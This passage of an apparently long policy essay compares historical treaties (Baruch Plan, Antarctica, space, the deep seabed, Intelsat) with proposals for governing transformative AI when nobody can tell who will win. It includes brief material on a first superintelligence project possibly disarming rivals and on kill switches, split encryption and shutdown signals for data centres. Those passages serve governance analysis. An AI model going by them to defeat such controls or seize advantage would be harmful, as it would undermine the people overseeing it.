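Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June, made it harsher. Under his version, no state could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States had given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped the process after learning Soviet secrets.

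The Soviet plan, presented five days later, reversed the order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan.

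Young's hypothesis predicts this kind of dispute when everybody knows who is ahead. But the plan might have failed anyway, because mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and the two countries' interests clashed around the world. A study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes the plan as "an early, serious attempt", whereas Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

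An earlier opportunity had passed while the bomb was still unproven. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it, but they kept it secret. Uncertainty about the outcome could not help the two sides agree while one was hiding the project from the other.

Before the atomic bomb existed, the United States promised to keep collaborating with Britain on atomic research, but it broke that promise after building the bomb first. British scientists had joined the American project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the agreement, passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

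The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but it expanded its arsenal from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The monopoly brought less influence than some officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets, and in 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. It ended when they first tested a bomb in August 1949. American restraint is encouraging, but no agreement had required it, and a few dozen bombs did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

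### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. Nobody knew whether the continent held minerals worth extracting. If it did, the seven claimants would have benefited most, provided the superpowers respected their claims.

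Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, soon after their scientists worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year. Under Article IV, no state gave up its claim or had to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty was in force, no state could make a new claim or strengthen an old one through its activities there. The treaty also banned military bases and nuclear explosions and allowed inspectors to visit any station at any time, but it did not mention minerals.

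Interest in Antarctic minerals grew after oil prices rose in the 1970s. In 1988 the treaty states negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 instead banned all mineral activity except research. *The Evolving Geopolitics of Polar Regions* describes the situation after mid-century as less certain. The ban does not expire, but from 2048 any state with voting rights under the treaty can call a conference to review it. If a change adopted there does not take effect within three years, any party can leave the protocol.

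No country has yet found a deposit in Antarctica that would repay the cost of mining it, so we don't know whether a country that stood to gain would keep its word.

### Space

In 1966 neither superpower could be sure of landing people on the Moon first. The Soviet Union had made the first soft landing there in February, with an unmanned craft. In May President Johnson called for a treaty, and by January 1967 both superpowers and dozens of other states had signed the Outer Space Treaty. Article II forbids any state to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies.

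American astronauts landed on the Moon first, thirty months later, and the United States kept its promise not to claim territory there. Congress declared that planting the flag was only a "symbolic gesture of national pride". The promise was easy to keep, since the United States had no use for lunar territory.

The ban on orbiting weapons left a gap that the Soviet Union soon exploited. In November 1967 the American defence secretary announced that the Soviets were probably developing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth. He accepted that this would not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

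The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the 1967 treaty but has fewer than 20 parties, compared with more than 110 for the earlier treaty. It declares the Moon's resources to be the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up a system for sharing the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. The value of those resources was as uncertain in 1979 as it had been in 1967, but it was already clear that the United States and the Soviet Union were far more likely than anyone else to reach them. Neither signed the agreement, and China and Russia are not parties to it.

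The Moon Agreement also postpones the detailed sharing rules until mining is nearly possible, when the likely miners will know who they are and have the most reason to resist them.

Since then the United States, the leading space power, has interpreted an ambiguity in the 1967 treaty in its own favour. The treaty forbids states to appropriate the Moon but is unclear about who owns material taken from it. A 2015 American law allows American citizens to own resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, principles for lunar exploration that the United States launched in 2020, likewise state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. More than 50 countries have signed them.

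### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of it are covered in potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970 with no votes against. By the time negotiators wrote the details, however, the likely winners were clear. Companies from the United States, western Europe and Japan were developing mining equipment, and countries that mined the same metals on land expected to lose.

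The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 put deep-seabed minerals under an International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, one of which the Authority could keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The miner also had to offer the Enterprise its technology on fair commercial terms. Under one payment option, the miner would pay 5 percent of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12 percent after that. Other rules capped production to protect mines on land.

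The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. Most of the early ratifications came from developing countries, which had neither the technology nor the money to start mining.

Negotiators rewrote the rules in 1994, before the convention took effect. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production caps, the payment schedule and the duty of member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Britain and Germany then joined, but the US Senate never approved the treaty. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s and commercial mining looked remote, so developing countries gave up less than it may seem. Negotiators kept the two-site rule and the principle that the Authority should share the proceeds fairly.

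The dispute returned when mining seemed nearer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The Authority's head objected that no state may authorise such mining outside the convention. China also objected; it sponsors more of the Authority's exploration contracts than any other country. In January 2026 the US government finalised a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

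The United States has not joined the convention, so it is not breaking a treaty commitment, though its critics argue that the common-heritage principle now binds everyone. Members still have some leverage, because the convention forbids them to recognise mining rights obtained outside it. The Metals Company's plans relied on a Swiss-based ship operator and a Japanese smelter, and both countries are members.

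### What else could explain the pattern?

The treaties of 1959 and 1967 did best, and uncertainty is only one of the things that set them apart.

| Rules | Unclear who would gain | Little at stake | Easy to check | Both superpowers wanted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | No | No | No | No agreement |
| Antarctic Treaty | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Still in force |
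| Moon Agreement | No | Yes | Partly | No | Few parties |
| Seabed rules of 1982 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Rewritten in 1994 |

Low stakes probably helped states agree on Antarctica. In *The Arctic in World Affairs*, Young (1989) describes how the same two superpowers kept missile submarines and bombers in the Arctic, where the Soviet Union also drew over 60 percent of its oil and gas. He saw little prospect of demilitarising the region as the 1959 treaty had demilitarised Antarctica. But the Arctic also differed from Antarctica in that nobody disputed which countries owned its land. Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the Moon Agreement failed even though lunar mining was worth nothing to anyone at the time.

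Easy verification is a weaker explanation for why states agreed on some rules and not others. Inspectors can enter Antarctic bases, but states also agreed to the Outer Space Treaty, which gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite in orbit. Mining ships on the open ocean are easy to see, yet states still disagree about whether they may mine there.

Superpower interest fits every row of the table, but it explains little, because it mostly means that treaties work when the strongest states want them. Uncertainty about who would gain may be part of why they wanted them. When Johnson proposed the space treaty, the Soviets had just beaten the Americans to a soft landing on the Moon, so a ban on territorial claims protected the United States if it lost the race there. Historians would need records of officials reasoning this way to show that it motivated them.

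The evidence also doesn't suggest that a dominant state has to impose the rules. Levy, Young and Zürn report in *The Study of International Regimes* (1995) that recent case studies gave little support to the theory that agreements depend on a dominant state, and they suggest examining whether rough equality among the parties helps. They also warn that much of this research rests on single cases or small samples. If two of the five sets of rules had succeeded purely by chance, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two where it was least clear who would gain. The five are also not independent, because the space treaty's drafters had the Antarctic treaty as a model, and the Moon and seabed rules share the idea of common heritage.

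### How much does this say about AI?

None of the four cases combines great uncertainty about the winner with a prize that might be decisive. The winner was uncertain for Antarctica and the Moon, and the bomb came closest to being a decisive prize. These cases therefore cannot establish whether uncertainty would still help states agree on rules when a government thinks its survival depends on the outcome.

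Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI could be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Private companies develop it, it already earns money around the world, and it is harder to monitor from outside. Extra nuclear weapons also add much less value once a state has enough to retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think their relations are less zero-sum.

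AI companies are more like the seabed miners than the astronauts, because they have investors, working technology and a clear idea of what a sharing rule would cost them. They also have far more money at stake than the miners did in 1982.

An agreement might survive a moderate change in the balance of power. Levy and colleagues find that established rules often outlast the conditions that produced them, partly because officials who want to keep the rules can cite them in arguments at home. They point to a study of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which some Americans and Soviets used to argue against policies that would have violated it. But the United States, by then much stronger than Russia, gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left the treaty in June 2002. States can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice.

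States agreed on the Outer Space Treaty about eight months after Johnson proposed it, helped by principles they had already adopted at the UN in 1963. The seabed rules took nine years of formal negotiation and another twelve to revise. The Outer Space Treaty consisted mostly of prohibitions, whereas the seabed rules set out what the likely winners had to hand over. If AI negotiations went the same way, governments could agree on a few prohibitions while the winner was still unknown, but they might not have rules for sharing the gains ready until it was clear who would have to give up a share.

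## How should a government choose when it cannot tell who will win?

While governments negotiate over AI, they have to decide what to do if the talks fail or take too long. A government can try to build transformative AI first, build it with other countries, keep several developers roughly even, or stop everyone from building it. The choice depends heavily on how much officials think being first matters. In the crisis exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis less stable.

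### Four strategies

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of a national project. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, he thinks the US government will eventually have to forbid private work on transformative AI and run the project itself. This would put the country's best chips and researchers in one place, under military-grade security, so the project could finish well ahead of its rivals.

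The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project led by democracies. Its members would pool their money and chips, and agree not to train the most advanced models separately.

A third group wants to keep several developers in balance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy". It includes deterrence by sabotage and, according to Mazarr, staying competitive and preventing advanced chips from spreading uncontrollably. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration" to avoid a future of closed, centralised AI.

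The Future of Life Institute and some members of Congress want a moratorium on superintelligence. Under it, governments would ban training above a certain level and monitor chips to enforce the ban.

| Strategy | If one's own side would gain a decisive lead | If a rival would | If nobody would |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Wins the whole prize, but risks a seizure of power at home | Loses the race and has no guarantees | Pays for a race that settles nothing |
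| Joint project | Gives part of the prize to its partners | Is protected if the rival is a member and the controls hold | Shares the costs and still has AI to sell |
| Several developers in balance | Has to hold back its own leading developer | Can slow the rival if it notices in time | Keeps its independence, but competition may still weaken safety |
| Moratorium | Postpones the prize | Gains most if the rival obeys, and loses most if it cheats | Gives up useful AI to prevent a lead that was never coming |

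A moratorium also has to end safely. If chips kept improving during the ban, developers could make a very sudden jump when it was over.

If nobody can gain a decisive lead, all four strategies may focus on the wrong thing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects the idea of a sprint to a finish line and recommends a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country with slightly worse AI could score higher than a rival if it handled accidents better.

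### How Intelsat shared control

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a worldwide satellite network alone, but it chose to share ownership. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, suggests the resulting organisation, Intelsat, as a model for governing AI. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set it up in 1964. They invested in it and paid to use it, and they received satellite service, a share of the returns and free access to its inventions. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

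Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which officials first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent as well, which required some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly that much between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

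The United States had several reasons to share control. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

Members signed the agreement only two years after Congress passed the law creating COMSAT, partly because they were few and postponed the hardest questions. Because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, the United States accepted less influence later in return for control at the start. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent.

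That bargain would be harder to repeat with AI. A country that expects its lead to grow has more to lose by promising to give up control later. Forethought recognises that the United States might refuse such a bargain. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

Secrecy is another difficulty. One commenter in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. Armed forces kept their most sensitive satellite communications on separate systems, but that may be harder with AI because the same general model might both run a call centre and plan a cyberattack.

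### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill turns the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he presents as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and divide ownership as follows:

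| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Other members, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% |

Half of the 10 percent would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, a country with 1 percent of the world's people would receive about 0.08 percent of the project.

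The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, so any four founders could block a major decision.

The founders' separate consent could matter more than the vote count. Companies and individuals would get no votes with their shares. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or just over two-thirds of the votes.

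These rules would also matter far more than Intelsat's did. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says it is plausible that the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military without bloodshed. To keep the United States from taking over, MacAskill would put half the project's data centres in other founding countries and give all the founders access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. But the project has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone could copy it at that point, which a kill switch could not undo.

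The timing is another weakness. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Negotiators might therefore settle those terms after the project had made one member too strong to bargain with.

MacAskill would invite China to join the project, though not as a founder. Countries that did not join but stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some AI services and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Beijing could see this as an American bid for dominance funded with allied money, which might provoke the kind of attack that the project is meant to prevent.

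### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a design based on companies instead of a treaty. People, funds and governments worldwide would be able to buy shares in whichever companies develop AGI. The host government would still regulate them and could forbid unsafe products, but it would promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Anyone with the means can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, so Bostrom considers the present situation a rough version of his plan.

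In his example of a single American company, no foreign country could own more than perhaps 20 percent. The company would have three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Bostrom uses these numbers only as an illustration, but they show how the plan could share profits without sharing control. If the founders owned 1 percent of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else owned ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes, and a country that owned 20 percent of the company would have less than 2 percent.

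Poor people could afford few shares or none. Bostrom replies that a national project would be even more unequal. He uses the Gini index, where 0 means everybody has the same amount and values near 1 mean very few people have almost everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of humanity would own nothing. This is a reasonable argument that the plan is fairer than nationalisation, but a weak one that it is fair, since both figures are close to the maximum. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who can't afford them.

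The main threat to investors is that the host government will seize the company once it becomes valuable enough. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders, at home and abroad, would resist this. The company could also place data centres in other countries and let foreign governments jointly shut down those in the United States. Suppose nine countries each send a regular coded signal, and the US data centres run only while they receive at least four. Shutting them down would then require any six countries to stop sending their signals.

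Shares would do less for a rival government's security than for its finances. China could own a fifth of an American company and still be unable to use the company's best model, because the US government might restrict its sale. Bostrom accepts that investment rights wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today. He thinks they might reduce the urgency slightly, and could be decisive if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

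The plan works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. A single company could pause at a dangerous moment without losing the race, but it would have more power than any one of several companies would. He intends the plan only for the period before full superintelligence.

His plan would be quicker to start than an Intelsat for AI and would need less public money, but the joint project would give allied governments a clearer say over the most important decisions. Both leave the host country with most of the physical power, so both depend on whether anyone can enforce the host's promises.

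### A choice with invented numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how a government's best choice can depend on the odds. Each figure rates a result for that government from 0 to 100, and the columns show who would gain a decisive lead in an all-out race.

| Strategy | Own side would win | Rival would win | Nobody would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Verified agreement | 60 | 50 | 65 |
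| Pause alone | 40 | 5 | 60 |

If the government gives the three columns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the expected value of racing is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 56. The next table also gives each strategy's worst result and its largest regret, which is the furthest it falls short of the best strategy in any column.

| Strategy | Expected value at 50/30/20 | Expected value at 70/20/10 | Worst result | Largest regret |
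|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 56 | 69 | 10 | 40 |
| Verified agreement | 58 | 58.5 | 50 | 30 |
| Pause alone | 33.5 | 35 | 5 | 50 |

The agreement has a slightly higher expected value than racing at the first set of odds, but a much lower one at the second. If the chance that nobody wins stays at 20 percent, racing becomes better once the government's chance of winning exceeds about 53 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance accurately enough to tell 50 percent from 53.

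The agreement has the best worst-case result and the smallest maximum regret whatever the odds. A cautious government might therefore choose it without estimating the odds. But a government that followed such a rule would choose the agreement even if it were 99 percent sure of winning, with an expected loss of about 29 points. Rules that ignore the odds deserve more weight when the odds are guesses, as they are for any race that might last ten years.

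The danger of racing could also make the agreement the better choice. Suppose racing carries a further 20 percent risk of a disaster worth 0, which the agreement avoids. At odds of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the value of racing falls from 69 to 55, below the agreement's 58.5. Using a series of game models, Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that growing catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

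The agreement does well in this example only because it is verified. If it sometimes failed without the government noticing, the government would then be no better off than if it had paused alone. The agreement's worst result would be 5 instead of 50, which is lower than the worst result of racing. At the first set of odds, the agreement would have to hold about 92 percent of the time to be the better choice. If inspectors caught cheating early enough for the government to resume racing without loss, the agreement would be at least as good as racing however often it failed.

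### Who acts in an emergency?

Even a well-designed balance of power could be dangerous if the world suddenly needed someone to take charge. Bostrom and colleagues want power to stay widely distributed, as insurance for those who do not win. They also want "conditional stabilisation", meaning that someone must be able to take drastic measures in time if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. These measures might include worldwide surveillance, suppressing dangerous knowledge or establishing a singleton.

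The two aims conflict because an actor strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth could probably also take away everyone else's guaranteed power. The word "conditional" limits when the actor should use its strength, but the actor must already have it. Bostrom and colleagues identify both aims as directions in which superintelligence should push policy, but they do not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

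Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of an emergency that only a dominant actor could stop, and a 10 percent chance that such an actor would abuse its power, with equally bad results. Creating the actor would then make the world less safe. A compromise, such as a joint body with a 3 percent chance of abusing its power, would be better than nothing even if it acted too late in a fifth of emergencies, because the total risk would be about 4 percent rather than 5.

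Emergency powers fit most naturally in a joint project, since its members could require one another's consent. But consent takes time, and Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to impose worldwide rules much faster than they usually agree on treaties. Members could authorise a few narrow actions in advance, such as shutting down a data centre, and require a vote within days to continue them. If several developers were in balance, the leading governments would have to agree during the crisis. A national project could act fastest, but nobody outside it could stop it from declaring a false emergency.

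### Keeping options open

A government that distrusts its own forecasts can put off the choice and prepare for several outcomes. Winter and Bullock call their version of this "radical optionality". They assume that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that governments need a long time to build the capacity to regulate it well. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation now but begin building that capacity immediately. Governments would:

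- require AI developers to report on their most advanced systems
- protect employees who disclose dangers
- share information with close allies
- write legal definitions that officials can update quickly
- learn to test models before their release
- set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft

They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to place almost no burden on companies. That seems optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. The measures would also help a government carry out whichever of the four strategies it later chose, including a national project. An official who knew every company's secrets and had flexible legal powers would be well placed to regulate the companies or take one over.

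Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, similarly compare six broad strategies for the United States and then identify several "no-regret" steps with which to begin. Participants in RAND's exercises suggested that the government also prepare to find out quickly whether a new AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage.

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, borrows a term from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This suits a world in which nobody gains a decisive lead, and it could limit the damage if a rival got moderately ahead.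 It would fail against a decisive advantage, so it is partly a bet that resilience can prevent a lead from becoming decisive.

Critics can object that all these plans involve delay, which carries its own risks. While a government prepares, companies keep training models, the leader may pull further ahead, and rivals may conclude that the government has decided to race. The option of restraint also disappears sooner than the option of racing. A government can leave an agreement and start racing within months, but after years of racing it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted restraint.

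In the invented example, if the government could wait until it learned who would win and still have every strategy available, it could choose the best result in each column. At odds of 50, 30 and 20 percent, its expected value would rise from 58 to 73. But a rival that learned it was going to win would no longer sign an agreement, so the government would get 10 in that column instead of 50, and its expected value from waiting would be 61. That is only 3 points more than signing now, so if another year of racing reduced the expected value by more than 3 points, the government would do better to sign before it knew the winner.
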